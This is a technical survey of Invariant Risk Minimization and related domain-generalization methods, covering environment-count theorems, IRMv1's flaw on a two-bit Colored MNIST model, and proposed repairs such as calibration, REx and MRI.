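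A third environment with means (3, 0) would not help, because the sum would again have mean 3 and IRM would keep its old predictor. Even a hundred environments would not help if the two spurious means added up to 3 in all of them. The theorem excludes this by requiring the means to be in general position. With two spurious features, no three environments may lie on one line when their means are plotted as points. With three spurious features, no four may lie on one plane, and so on.

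Means drawn at random from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability one, so Rosenfeld and colleagues consider the condition mild. But real environments are not random draws, and means that lie close to a line are nearly as bad as means that lie on it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this for a similar regression model. Its general condition also requires one more environment than there are spurious features. When the environments vary in every spurious direction, the amount of data needed grows with 1/γ², where γ measures how far apart the spurious means are. Halving the differences between environments therefore quadruples the data required, and a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

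The same counting applies with more features. If the variances are equal, each environment after the first imposes one equation on the weights of a spurious combination. With 100 spurious features and 10 environments, the combinations that satisfy all nine equations form a 91-dimensional space. Only one of those dimensions carries information about the label, but that is enough to make IRM fail.

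### One more environment when the variances differ

The threshold needs a small correction. The proof of the first result uses general position and also a condition on the variances, which no choice of means and variances satisfies with exactly dₑ + 1 environments. The conclusion still holds in that case if the variances are equal, as in the example with three environments, but it can fail if they differ.

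Suppose there is one spurious feature S and two environments, so the number of environments exceeds dₑ. S has mean 3 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 4 and variance 2 in the second. C has mean 1 and variance 1 as before. The combination 2C + S has mean 5 and variance 5 in the first environment, and mean 6 and variance 6 in the second. The ratio of mean to variance is 1 in both, so the same predictor is optimal in both. It is 98.7% and 99.3% accurate in training, so IRM selects it over C. If the mean of S in the first environment changed sign, its accuracy there would fall to 32.7%.

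One more environment generally removes such combinations, so dₑ + 2 is the safer count when variances differ. The correction matters little when dₑ is large and does not affect the second result.

### Predictors that use only spurious features

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM's solution can rely entirely on spurious features. With dₑ environments or fewer, there is a predictor that satisfies the constraint without using any invariant features. It makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in any environment where the spurious combination has a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than the invariant features do together, and the labels are not too unbalanced. In the example, the ratio is 2.12 for the spurious combination and 1 for the invariant features.

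The paper simulated random spurious means to see how often this happens. When the spurious variance was 1, the ratio for the spurious combination was close to √(dₑ − E), where E is the number of environments. If the means of the invariant features are drawn from a standard Gaussian, their ratio is about the square root of the number of invariant features. With 100 spurious features and 10 invariant ones, the purely spurious predictor would therefore have the higher ratio until there were about 90 environments.

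### The earlier count

Arjovsky and colleagues had already shown that more than d − r + d/r environments in general position are enough for linear IRM, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that the featuriser produces. (Their theorem uses a related but more complicated version of general position.) In the example above, d is 3 and r is 1, so the formula gives more than five environments, although three are enough. With 100 spurious and 10 invariant features, it gives more than 111.

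The difference becomes very large when there are many more inputs than underlying features. For an image with 784 pixels and a featuriser that produces 10 features, the formula requires more than 852 environments, no matter how few of the underlying features are spurious. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the theorem does not connect r to the objective that IRM minimises and does not establish what happens with fewer environments.

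The older theorem assumes less. It covers regression with data that need not be Gaussian, and it allows any correlation between spurious and invariant features. Arjovsky and colleagues called their theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

### Why other penalties have the same problem

Several later methods replace IRM's constraint with a stricter one. REx, for example, penalises differences in loss between environments. This makes no difference in the two-environment example, because (S₁ + S₂)/√2 has the same distribution given the label in both environments. Any predictor built on it and C therefore has the same loss in both, and the REx penalty is zero whatever its weight. A penalty on differences in any other statistic of these features and the label would also be zero.

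This argument relies on equal variances. If they differ, a combination that satisfies IRM's constraint will usually have different losses in different environments, and REx will penalise it. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this penalty by choosing a different combination, whose mean is proportional to the standard deviation instead of the variance. Its error rate is the same in every environment, so a version of REx that measures loss by error rate cannot penalise it. REx therefore excludes some of the wrong solutions that IRM allows, but it allows others.

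### Simulations near the threshold

Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six spurious features. A predictor using only the invariant features was 71.9% accurate, while one using the spurious features could reach 99.8% on data like the training data. They trained IRM five times with different spurious means, then reversed the correlation between the spurious features and the label.

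With up to six environments, IRM behaved much like ERM and failed after the reversal. With seven or more, it did far better and came close to the best invariant predictor. A few runs found the invariant solution with exactly six environments, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned, so the authors looked for one setting that worked in all five runs.

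*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that included three of IRM's inventors, presents six small test problems with known answers. One is close to the model above, with five weak invariant features and five strong spurious ones. With three environments, IRMv1 got 48% to 49% of the test cases wrong, about as bad as guessing. Its error approached the best possible with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features.

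Another of their problems, which extends the regression example with causes and effects of Y, gave a different result. Its environments change the variance of the noise in the causes and in Y. There were again five spurious features and three environments, but IRMv1 came fairly close to the best possible error. In the third environment, its mean squared error was 21.3, against 19.9 for the ideal predictor and 24.2 for ERM. Adding more spurious features did not make IRMv1 perform worse. A single change in noise level alters the relationship between Y and all of its effects at once, so there may be no combination of effects whose relationship to Y stays the same. The count of dₑ + 1 therefore applies to environments that shift each spurious mean separately, and does not carry over to every linear problem.

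### Methods that need fewer environments

In a talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that having more than dₑ environments seemed unachievable in practice, and asked whether √dₑ or even log dₑ could be enough under the right assumptions. Environments probably differ in their variances as well as their means, and a method that also used the differences in variance might need fewer environments.

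*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gives two methods for the same model. The first computes the average of the examples with Y = 1 in each environment and finds directions in which these averages do not vary. With means (2, 1) and (1, 2), the averages differ only in S₁ − S₂, so S₁ + S₂ looks as invariant as C. This method therefore also needs dₑ + 1 environments, although it avoids IRM's difficult optimisation and works whether or not the variances differ.

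Their second method subtracts one environment's covariance matrix for the examples with Y = 1 from another's. The invariant features have the same variance in both, so they cancel. If the spurious variance were 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, the difference would be zero for C and non-zero for every combination of S₁ and S₂, including their sum. When the variances differ like this, two environments are enough for any number of spurious features. If the spurious variances are equal, as in the original example, the difference is zero for every feature, so the method can't distinguish C from S₁ and S₂.

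In simulations with five spurious features, the covariance method matched the ideal predictor with two environments when the variances differed, while the method based on averages needed six. Both had 10,000 examples per environment. With less data or only slightly different variances, sampling noise could hide the difference the covariance method depends on.

Having more classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. The follow-up paper *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extends the first method to k classes and, by using the averages of several classes, lowers the requirement to dₑ/k + 1 environments, rounded up. With 100 spurious features and 10 classes, the method needs 11 environments instead of 101. The regression version still needs dₑ + 1.

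The logarithmic count that the talk had raised as a possibility came from a group that included Rosenfeld and Risteski. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, assume that each environment adds its own random component to the covariances of the spurious features. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Divide the environments into small groups that do not overlap.
2. Using the first group, find the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances match across all its environments, and discard everything else.
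3. Repeat with the next group, starting from the combinations that survived.
4. Stop when only as many dimensions remain as there are invariant features, and train an ordinary classifier on them.

Invariant features match in every group, so they survive every round. Some spurious combinations match in the first group by chance, but few also match in a new group with its own random covariances. With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions. A thousand spurious features would take about ten rounds, and the number of environments needed per round grows only logarithmically. The algorithm requires the number of invariant features as an input.

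This extra variation does not help IRM in this model, though it is a good argument for methods that compare covariances. Chen and colleagues prove that with dₑ or fewer environments, and linearly independent means, some purely spurious combination still has the same best weight in every environment. Each environment restricts the combination's weights to the surface of an ellipsoid that passes through the origin. The surfaces from dₑ environments almost always meet in an even number of points. The origin, where all the weights are zero, is one of them, so there must be at least one more, and it gives a usable spurious predictor.

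Chen and colleagues also tested the algorithm on simulated data with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features, using 3 to 15 environments. For the same number of environments, it had the highest test accuracy of the methods they compared, and IRM and ERM needed many more. They acknowledge that the theory assumes a linear model with fairly special properties. With neural networks and noisy images of digits, the matching stage no longer extracted features informative about the label, so they trained the matching and the classifier together.

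Methods that match means or covariances need fewer environments, but they also assume that the invariant features themselves have the same distribution, given the label Y, in every environment. IRM assumes only that the average of Y given those features stays the same. In the earlier example with one cause and one effect, the variance of the cause X₁ rises from 10 to 20, so a method that matched distributions would discard X₁, although it is the right feature to keep. A hospital with older patients or a camera with a different lens could cause the same problem, so which assumption is safer depends on the application.

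### Random instead of worst-case environments

All these counts are for a predictor that must work in any new environment, including one chosen to break it. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, require only an acceptable error, say below 30%, in almost every new environment. They assume that the training environments and the new ones are random draws from the same population, and that some predictor in the class under consideration has acceptable error in all of them. They neither assume a causal model nor distinguish invariant features from spurious ones.

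The number of training environments needed depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest collection of environments in which, for every subset, some predictor does well in exactly that subset and badly in the rest. If the environments are all similar, the dimension can be as low as 1. In the worst case it is proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of predictors is. For linear classifiers the VC dimension is one more than the number of features, so the number of environments needed in the worst case is again roughly linear in the number of features.

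Their algorithm minimises the largest error across the training environments rather than looking for invariance. In the two-environment example, it would choose the same predictor as ERM and IRM. That choice would be reasonable if environments like (−2, −1) were rare in the population, but bad if the population changed after training.

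## Coloured digits and a penalty that accepts colour

In the linear model, enough varied environments force IRM to drop the spurious features. But the IRMv1 penalty can be exactly zero for a predictor that relies on colour, even with unlimited data, and adding environments may not fix this. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found this flaw in a simplified version of Colored MNIST, the experiment that had made IRM look promising.

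### Colored MNIST as two bits

In Colored MNIST, only whether the digit is low or high and whether it is red or green help to predict an image's label. Kamath and colleagues therefore replace the image with two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each bit is a copy of Y whose sign is flipped independently, with probability α for the digit and β for the colour. Only β differs between environments, so the digit is the invariant feature and the colour is the spurious one. The original experiment has α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test.

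A predictor assigns a number to each of the four combinations of bits, and its loss is half the squared difference between that number and Y. The best prediction under this loss is the average of Y, so a prediction of 0.8 means a 90% probability that Y is 1. There is no network to train and no sampling error, so any failure must come from the objective.

In the original setting, the objective works. ERM relies on the colour and has a test loss of 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero. IRM relies on the digit and has a loss of 0.375 in every environment.

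### Any function, or only a multiplier

The full version of IRM lets the final predictor w be any function of the features, so the average of Y must match across environments for each value of the features. The four inputs form 15 non-empty groups, and Kamath and colleagues found that the average of Y is independent of β in only five of them. A featuriser can therefore sort the inputs by digit, by whether digit and colour agree, or not at all. Under the last two, Y averages zero in every group, so the best prediction is zero. Full IRM allows only two predictors, the zero predictor and the digit bit multiplied by 1 − 2α. Any two environments with different β are enough to exclude all others.

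IRMv1 checks much less, because its w is only a single number that multiplies every prediction. Linear IRM requires the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier to be exactly zero in every environment, and IRMv1 approaches that condition as the penalty weight λ grows.

Arjovsky and colleagues justified the simplification partly by proving that, for linear predictors, a final layer with many weights accepts nothing that a single multiplier would reject. They also pointed out that a flexible featuriser can produce any invariant predictor by itself, with w = 1, so linear IRM accepts every predictor that full IRM accepts. It might also accept others, and they left open whether any of those would have a low enough training loss to be chosen. They expected that minimising the training loss would generally push the features towards a state where w = 1 was optimal among all functions.

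With a single multiplier, errors can cancel. Suppose a predictor is overconfident about some images and underconfident about others. Scaling up its predictions would help on the underconfident images and hurt on the overconfident ones. If the two effects balance, the slope is zero, so the penalty is zero despite the errors.

### Solving for the predictors that pass

When the digit bit is 1, let a be the prediction if the colour bit agrees with the digit bit, and b the prediction if it disagrees. The problem is symmetric, so the predictions for a digit bit of −1 are −a and −b. A predictor ignores colour exactly when a = b.

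The slope of the loss with respect to the multiplier is the average of (prediction − Y) × prediction. Setting it to zero gives

a²(1 − α − β + 2αβ) + b²(α + β − 2αβ) − a(1 − α − β) − b(β − α) = 0.

Nothing here is squared in β, so for given a and b the left-hand side is a straight line in β. A straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. Two training environments therefore impose the condition for every possible β, including the one at test. Both the constant term and the coefficient of β must vanish:

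(1 − α)a² + αb² − (1 − α)a + αb = 0

(a − b)(1 − (1 − 2α)(a + b)) = 0

One way to satisfy the second equation is a = b. The first equation then reduces to a² = (1 − 2α)a, so a is either 0 or 1 − 2α. These solutions give the two predictors that full IRM accepts.

The other way is a + b = s, where s = 1/(1 − 2α). Substituting b = s − a into the first equation gives

a² − sa + αs(s + 1) = 0.

The roots of this equation add up to s, so if one is a, the other is b. When α = 0.1, s is 1.25 and the roots are 0.9557 and 0.2943. Linear IRM therefore accepts a predictor with a = 0.9557 and b = 0.2943, which is much more confident when the colour agrees with the digit. It also accepts the predictor with these values swapped, which is more confident when they disagree.

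The equation has two different real roots only if α(1 − α) is less than 1/8, so α must be below about 0.1464 or above about 0.8536. Kamath and colleagues first found the extra predictors numerically. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, then sent them the algebra that explains the threshold.

The original Colored MNIST experiment happens to flip a quarter of the labels, so α = 0.25 and α(1 − α) = 0.1875. At that value the extra predictors do not exist and linear IRM agrees with full IRM, so this flaw cannot appear.

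Kamath and colleagues found that the flaw also occurs with the logistic loss, which is more common in classification than squared error, when α is below about 0.077. When α = 0.05 and the training environments have β = 0.1 and 0.2, linear IRM gives the digit's label a probability of 99% if the colour agrees and 71% if it disagrees. The correct invariant prediction is 95% in both cases.

### Worse than ordinary training

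Kamath and colleagues compared the methods at α = 0.1, using training environments with β = 0.2 and 0.25 and a test environment with β = 0.9.

| Predictor | a | b | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Test loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

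(The paper gives ERM's test loss as 0.28, but the predictions it lists for ERM work out to 0.30. The ranking is the same either way.)

Linear IRM does worse at test than ERM, which does not enforce invariance. The difference between a and b is 0.66 for linear IRM and 0.49 for ERM, so the constraint increases the reliance on colour. Raising the penalty weight λ makes this worse, because the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the linear IRM predictor as λ grows.

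In the first training environment, when the digit bit is 1, Y averages 0.946 if the colour agrees and 0.385 if it disagrees. Linear IRM predicts 0.956 and 0.294, which is slightly too high in the common case and much too low in the rarer one. These errors contribute 0.0069 and −0.0069 to the slope, so they cancel. In the second environment the true averages are 0.929 and 0.5, so both errors are larger, but they still cancel.

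The predictor's confidence is badly wrong at test time. When the digit and colour both point to 1, it gives that label a probability of 98%, but the true probability is 50%. When the colour disagrees with the digit, it gives the digit's label 65%, but the true probability is 99%.

Colour doesn't change this model's yes-or-no answers. ERM, full IRM and linear IRM all give the answer the digit indicates here, so all three are 90% accurate in every environment. Whenever α is below 0.1464, the extra predictors have positive a and b, so their answers always match the digit. The model's flaw is therefore in its confidence. This would matter to a doctor who orders a scan whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5%, but it wouldn't show up in a count of correct answers.

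### Why more environments may not help

All four predictors that pass in two environments pass in every environment, so a third environment cannot eliminate any of them. It can only change which of them has the lowest training loss.

When α = 0.1, the digit-only predictor has a loss of 0.18 in every environment. The loss of the predictor that relies on colour rises linearly with β and reaches 0.18 at β = 0.288. Linear IRM's choice depends on the average β, so adding a hundred environments with β below 0.28 would not change it. Adding one environment with random colours (β = 0.5) to the original two would raise the average to 0.317, and linear IRM would switch to the digit-only predictor. Above an average of about 0.71, it would choose the predictor that uses colour in reverse.

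Repeating the calculation for smaller α gives a cut-off close to 3α, about 0.146 when α = 0.05 and 0.03 when α = 0.01. So linear IRM uses the colour if it is wrong less than roughly three times as often as the digit. If the digit were wrong 1% of the time and the colour 10% of the time, linear IRM would correctly ignore the colour. Linear IRM can therefore work on a dataset with clean labels, but it fails over a range of error rates, not just at specially chosen values.

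The earlier theorems about the number of environments do not rule this out, even though there are two environments and only one spurious feature, because flipping a sign at random does not fit their assumptions. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume Gaussian features, and the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues assumes that Y is a linear function of the invariant features plus independent noise.

### The same failure in neural networks

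Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on real coloured digits. They ran each setting 100 times, with hyperparameters drawn at random from the ranges Arjovsky and colleagues had used, because the original choice for IRMv1 had relied on test results. In the original setting, with squared error, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM but fell short of the best invariant predictor. With α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.2 and 0.25, the two methods had about the same test loss, although the theory had predicted that IRMv1 would do worse.

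The theory assumes a model that can read every digit and an optimiser that finds the best solution, and neither assumption holds for a network trained on a finite sample. The network also received digit and colour combined in the same pixels. Kamath and colleagues therefore tried a second design with two branches. One branch reduced a greyscale image to a single number, the other reduced the colour to a single number, and a small layer combined the two. This design is closer to the two-bit problem, and it made IRMv1's disadvantage easier to see. The disadvantage was clearest when they also swapped the roles, making colour the invariant feature and the digit the spurious one. It was generally harder to see with the logistic loss.

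These experiments are good evidence that IRMv1's success on Colored MNIST depended on the amount of label noise. They are weaker evidence that IRMv1 does worse than ERM in practice, because that result depended on the architecture and the loss.

### Richer final predictors

The obvious repair is to let the final predictor be more than a multiplier. In the two-bit problem, a cubic polynomial is enough to close the gap between linear and full IRM. There are only four possible inputs, so the features take at most four values, and a cubic can match any function on those values.

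An image model can produce a different output for every image, so no fixed polynomial is sure to be enough. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) considers final predictors built from any limited set of nonlinear functions. The resulting conditions compare averages that depend on the environment, so meeting them doesn't guarantee invariance. A richer set should still exclude more of the wrong predictors, as the cubic does.

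Another way to test the full condition is to check the predictor's own probabilities. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 90% chance of being ill, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The same prediction therefore means different things in the two hospitals. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) require the model to be calibrated in every environment, so that its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. They prove that, for binary labels, this is equivalent to full IRM's condition, apart from a simple transformation of the outputs.

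Calibration catches the cancelling errors because it checks each prediction separately. Linear IRM's prediction of 0.294 fails, since the true averages are 0.385 and 0.5. Wald and colleagues turned the requirement into a training penalty and report that it finds the right classifier in a problem from Kamath and colleagues where IRMv1 does not. The penalty needs to be combined with an ordinary training loss, because a model that always predicts the overall average is also calibrated.

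The repaired penalty still requires varied environments. Wald and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian model much like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues studied, calibration excludes every spurious feature if there are more than twice as many environments as spurious features.

Patel (2026) generalises the condition using kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two values are. With a linear kernel on Y, the condition concerns only the average of Y given the features, as in full IRM. With a richer kernel, it covers the whole conditional distribution, as in ICP. The result depends only on the information that the features retain, so relabelling their values makes no difference. Under linear IRM, relabelling can change the result. The predictor with a = 0.956 and b = 0.294 passes, but one that distinguishes the same four inputs with slightly different numbers does not. Patel's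 experiments used the kernel condition to select variables, so they do not establish how well it would work for training a network.

### Comparing losses across environments

Another option is to keep the multiplier and add a second test. The digit-only predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both training environments, while the predictor that linear IRM chooses has a loss of 0.151 in one and 0.167 in the other. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore add the REx penalty on the variance of the losses to IRMv1. They prove that the combination accepts exactly the same predictors as full IRM in every two-bit problem. Tuning the penalty weight λ could not have achieved this, because the predictor that uses colour has zero penalty and a lower training loss than the digit-only predictor, so its total objective is lower at every λ.

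In the two-bit problem, the multiplier condition is redundant once the losses must be equal across environments. Among the predictors that meet this requirement, the digit-only one already has the lowest training loss, so REx with a large enough weight would find it without the multiplier condition.

The added test fixes the two-bit problem, but the combined method is less tolerant of changing noise than IRM, because REx penalises even the causal predictor when the noise in Y changes.

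### The reciprocal condition

Huh and Baidya propose a method called MRI, which reverses IRM's condition. It requires the average feature given the label to be the same in every environment, instead of the average label given the features. Its practical version requires only that the average of prediction × Y be equal across environments.

In the two-bit problem that average is

a(1 − α − β) + b(β − α),

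which changes with β at a rate of b − a. It is the same in two environments only if a = b. The reciprocal condition therefore excludes colour for every α, and minimising the training loss then gives the right prediction, 1 − 2α. The condition is also linear in the predictions, so the extra solutions that come from IRM's quadratic equation cannot arise. For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that it removes all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments are in general position. Their proof doesn't need Gaussian noise.

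They also tried a smaller change to IRMv1 that requires the slopes to be equal across environments but not necessarily zero. It failed in their test problem, where a predictor that used the spurious feature still met this requirement and had a lower training loss than the invariant predictor.

Huh and Baidya acknowledge that MRI depends on stronger assumptions, namely that both the labels and the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. The first regression example, which Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce IRM, violates these assumptions, and MRI would return nothing useful on it. In that example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, so the average of X₁ × Y is σ² and the average of X₂ × Y is 2σ². For a predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, the average of the prediction times Y is therefore (w₁ + 2w₂)σ², which can be equal at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if w₁ + 2w₂ = 0. Every such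 predictor is uncorrelated with Y, so the best of them is zero.

Huh and Baidya tested the method on the original Colored MNIST and on a version with fewer flipped labels. They report that 10% of labels were flipped in the second version, but their accuracies are more consistent with about 5%. For the results below, they trained IRMv1 and MRI with an algorithm that enforces the constraints more exactly than a fixed penalty does. They used the logistic loss, and guessing gives a loss of 0.69.

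| Method | Original: test accuracy | Original: test loss | Fewer flips: test accuracy | Fewer flips: test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 1.44 | 80% | 0.73 |
| IRMv1 | 66% | 0.69 | 91% | 0.47 |
| MRI | 65% | 0.64 | 90% | 0.29 |
| ERM with colour made uninformative | 74% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.24 |

IRMv1 and MRI are about equally accurate, but IRMv1 has a much higher loss in the version with fewer flips. The two-bit analysis predicts this, since IRMv1 wrongly accepts a predictor that answers correctly but with the wrong level of confidence. Huh and Baidya conclude that accuracy alone is a poor measure of invariance. Most papers on Colored MNIST report accuracy, which may have made the flaw harder to see.

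MRI did not improve accuracy on real photographs. When models had to tell birds from people, MRI scored 71% in new environments, compared with 75% for ERM. On photographs of opossums and raccoons from motion-triggered cameras, MRI scored 36% and ERM 39%. MRI's loss was lower than ERM's in both tasks. Huh and Baidya suggest that these environments overlap too little for either MRI or IRM to work well.

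### The linear form is still in use

None of these repairs has replaced the multiplier. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) still described huge gaps between the ideal form of IRM and its practical variants. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRMv1 to text classification tasks, including one that sorts news articles into four categories. It trains a linear layer on top of a frozen language model and computes the penalty with the original fixed multiplier.

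Lopez-Paz, who helped to invent IRM, writes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ERM "was limited", citing Kamath and colleagues among others. Lopez-Paz attributes this to the difficulty of the original optimisation problem, which led to approximations like IRMv1, and to the small amount of information in a label. Lopez-Paz also suggests looking for invariance in the reasoning that language models write out, but this is a sketch without experiments.

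### When full IRM chooses the wrong feature

Even a perfect implementation of full IRM could select a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average of Y given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature's value. Both features are therefore invariant, but their joint relation to Y changes between environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them.

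The first feature is zero a third of the time in every environment. The second is zero less often than that in the training environments, which makes it more informative there, so IRM selects it. In some new environments, however, the second feature is almost always zero. The relation that IRM learned still holds there, but the feature is rarely informative about Y, so predicting from it is hardly better than predicting zero every time. Predicting from the first feature would have given the same loss in every environment.

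## Nonlinear features that are invariant only near the training data

Enough varied environments can force a linear featuriser to drop the spurious features, but a neural network has more freedom. It can compute one function on inputs that resemble the training data and another on all other inputs, and the training data barely constrain the second. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this freedom to construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but behaves like ERM in distant environments.

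### Balls around the training environments

The label and features follow the same Gaussian model as in their linear results, with spurious means that differ between environments. But the input can now be any function of the features that loses no information, and the featuriser can be any function of the input. The construction has four steps:

1. For each training environment, draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features when Y = 1, and another around their mean when Y = −1.
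2. If an input's spurious features lie inside any ball, output its invariant features and set the spurious ones to zero.
3. If they lie outside every ball, output all the features.
4. Give the invariant features their best weights, and give the spurious features the weights that minimise the average training loss, as ERM would.

Inside the balls, this is the best invariant predictor. Outside them, it is ERM.

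With 100 spurious features, each with variance 1, a training input is typically about √100 = 10 units from the centre of its ball. The ball's radius is √(100ε), where ε can be any number above 1. If ε = 2, the radius is 14.1, and the share of training inputs outside the balls is at most exp(−100/8), or about 4 in a million. With 200 spurious features, that share would be at most 1 in 70 billion.

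Only these rare inputs contribute to the IRMv1 penalty, which shrinks with the square of their share of the inputs. If the training means have length 10, the bound in the proof is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. REx is no better at detecting the problem, because the predictor's error rate can differ between environments only on the same inputs.

The IRMv1 objective may even be lower for this predictor than for the invariant one. ERM usually fits the outside inputs better, which lowers the training loss in proportion to their share, while the penalty grows only with the square of that share. A training set of 50,000 examples would probably contain no input outside the balls, in which case both predictors would have the same loss and penalty. Lopez-Paz calls the IRM problem "doubly underspecified" because the learner has data from only some of the environments, and only finitely many examples from each.

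### What happens in a distant environment

With two training environments, the theorem guarantees that the predictor matches ERM on about 98% of test inputs if the test mean is at least 34 units from the centre of every ball. This distance is conservative, since more than 99.9% of test inputs would fall outside the balls even at 15 units.

More training environments add more balls, but this protects against the failure only if the balls cover the region where new environments might lie. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM could be expected to do just as well in that case.

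Matching ERM does not always lead to high error, so the theorem adds conditions that guarantee it. ERM's weights on the spurious features must work reasonably well in every training environment. The test mean must also be a reversed combination of the training means, −(α₁μ₁ + α₂μ₂ + …). This reversal must be strong enough to outweigh the invariant features, any label imbalance, and the ordinary variation in ERM's output. The error then exceeds 97.5% minus an upper bound on the share of test inputs inside the balls. That bound is about 2% here.

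For example, suppose the labels are balanced, the 10 invariant features have mean 1 and variance 1, and all 100 spurious features have means close to 1 in both training environments. If the spurious means are all −5 at test, the nearest centre is about 40 units away. The strength of the reversal, α₁‖μ₁‖² + α₂‖μ₂‖², is about 500. The theorem requires only about 31, so the predictor is wrong more than 95% of the time, although the invariant features alone would give 99.9% accuracy.

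Reversing a training environment would do no harm. If the spurious means were −1 at test, inputs with Y = 1 would fall in the balls drawn for Y = −1, where the predictor ignores the spurious features.

### How much the theorem proves

The proof shows that a bad, nearly optimal solution exists, but not that training finds it. Rosenfeld and colleagues build the predictor by hand, and a network trained by gradient descent might never learn to switch features at the edge of a ball. If a learning method places no limits on its functions, there is always some function that fits the training data and fails elsewhere. The theorem shows more specifically that the invariance penalty does almost nothing to steer training away from the hand-built predictor.

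Two other papers reach similar conclusions without using the balls. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that when the training environments are very similar, the IRMv1 penalty on a spurious feature can be small in training but large at test time. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) considers data from a single range of inputs. Two smooth functions can both realistically explain such data but diverge outside the range, so choosing between them requires either data from outside the range or an assumption about the function's structure.

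Kamath and colleagues reply that the ball example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the featuriser memorise the training environments. The test environment does barely overlap with the training environments, but the training environments can overlap each other heavily, as they do in the example above. Needing little overlap with the test environment is also less restrictive than it sounds when there are many features. If all the spurious means come from a standard Gaussian, on average about 98% of the inputs from a new environment fall outside the balls of two training environments. The predictor would act like ERM on those inputs, although ERM's error need not be high.

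### When invariance extends to new environments

Kamath and colleagues also ask what would guarantee that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments stays invariant in other environments. They describe each environment by a parameter θ. Requiring the family of environments to be continuous, meaning that small changes in θ make small changes in the data, is not enough.

Their counterexample uses the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. As θ goes from 0 to 1/4, the colour's error rate rises from 0 to 30% while the digit's stays at 10%. Above 1/4, the colour's error rate stays at 30% and the digit's climbs from 10% towards 100%. Someone with unlimited data from every environment with θ below 1/4 would find the digit invariant, yet it almost always gives the wrong label when θ is close to 1.

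Such a change of direction cannot happen in an analytic family. An analytic function equals a power series around every point, so its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. Suppose that there are finitely many inputs and labels, that their probabilities are all analytic in θ, and that the possible values of θ form a connected open region. Then for almost any two training environments, every predictor that satisfies full IRM is invariant across the whole family. This is because, for each group of inputs that a featuriser might merge, if the average of Y in that group depends on θ at all, two environments chosen at random have zero probability of giving the same average.

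The guarantee is weaker for linear IRM because the proof needs infinitely many training environments, which must fill a region of parameter values. The same is true of full IRM when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

Gaussian distributions vary analytically with their means, so the environments in the ball example also form an analytic family. The results are compatible because Kamath and colleagues require exact invariance, while the ball predictor has a tiny but non-zero penalty. A finite sample cannot reliably distinguish that penalty from zero.

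### Two invariant predictors with different worst cases

In Kamath and colleagues' problem with two three-valued features, full IRM chooses between the predictors 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂. X₁ is zero a third of the time, and X₂ is zero with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3. Under half the squared error, each predictor has a loss of 0.5 minus 0.045 times the probability that its feature is not zero. The losses are therefore:

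0.3X₁: 0.47

0.3X₂: 0.47 + 0.09θ

If every training environment has a negative θ, IRM selects 0.3X₂. This predictor's loss is 0.461 at θ = −0.1, but it approaches 0.5, the loss from always predicting zero, as θ approaches 1/3. Selecting it lowers the training loss by at most 0.015 and could raise the test loss by 0.03. The family is analytic, and almost any two environments identify all the invariant predictors, so IRM would make the same choice with more environments where θ is negative.

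Kamath and colleagues note that a stricter condition, requiring the joint distribution of the feature and Y to be the same in every environment, would select 0.3X₁. However, no feature can meet that condition if the proportion of each label changes between environments.

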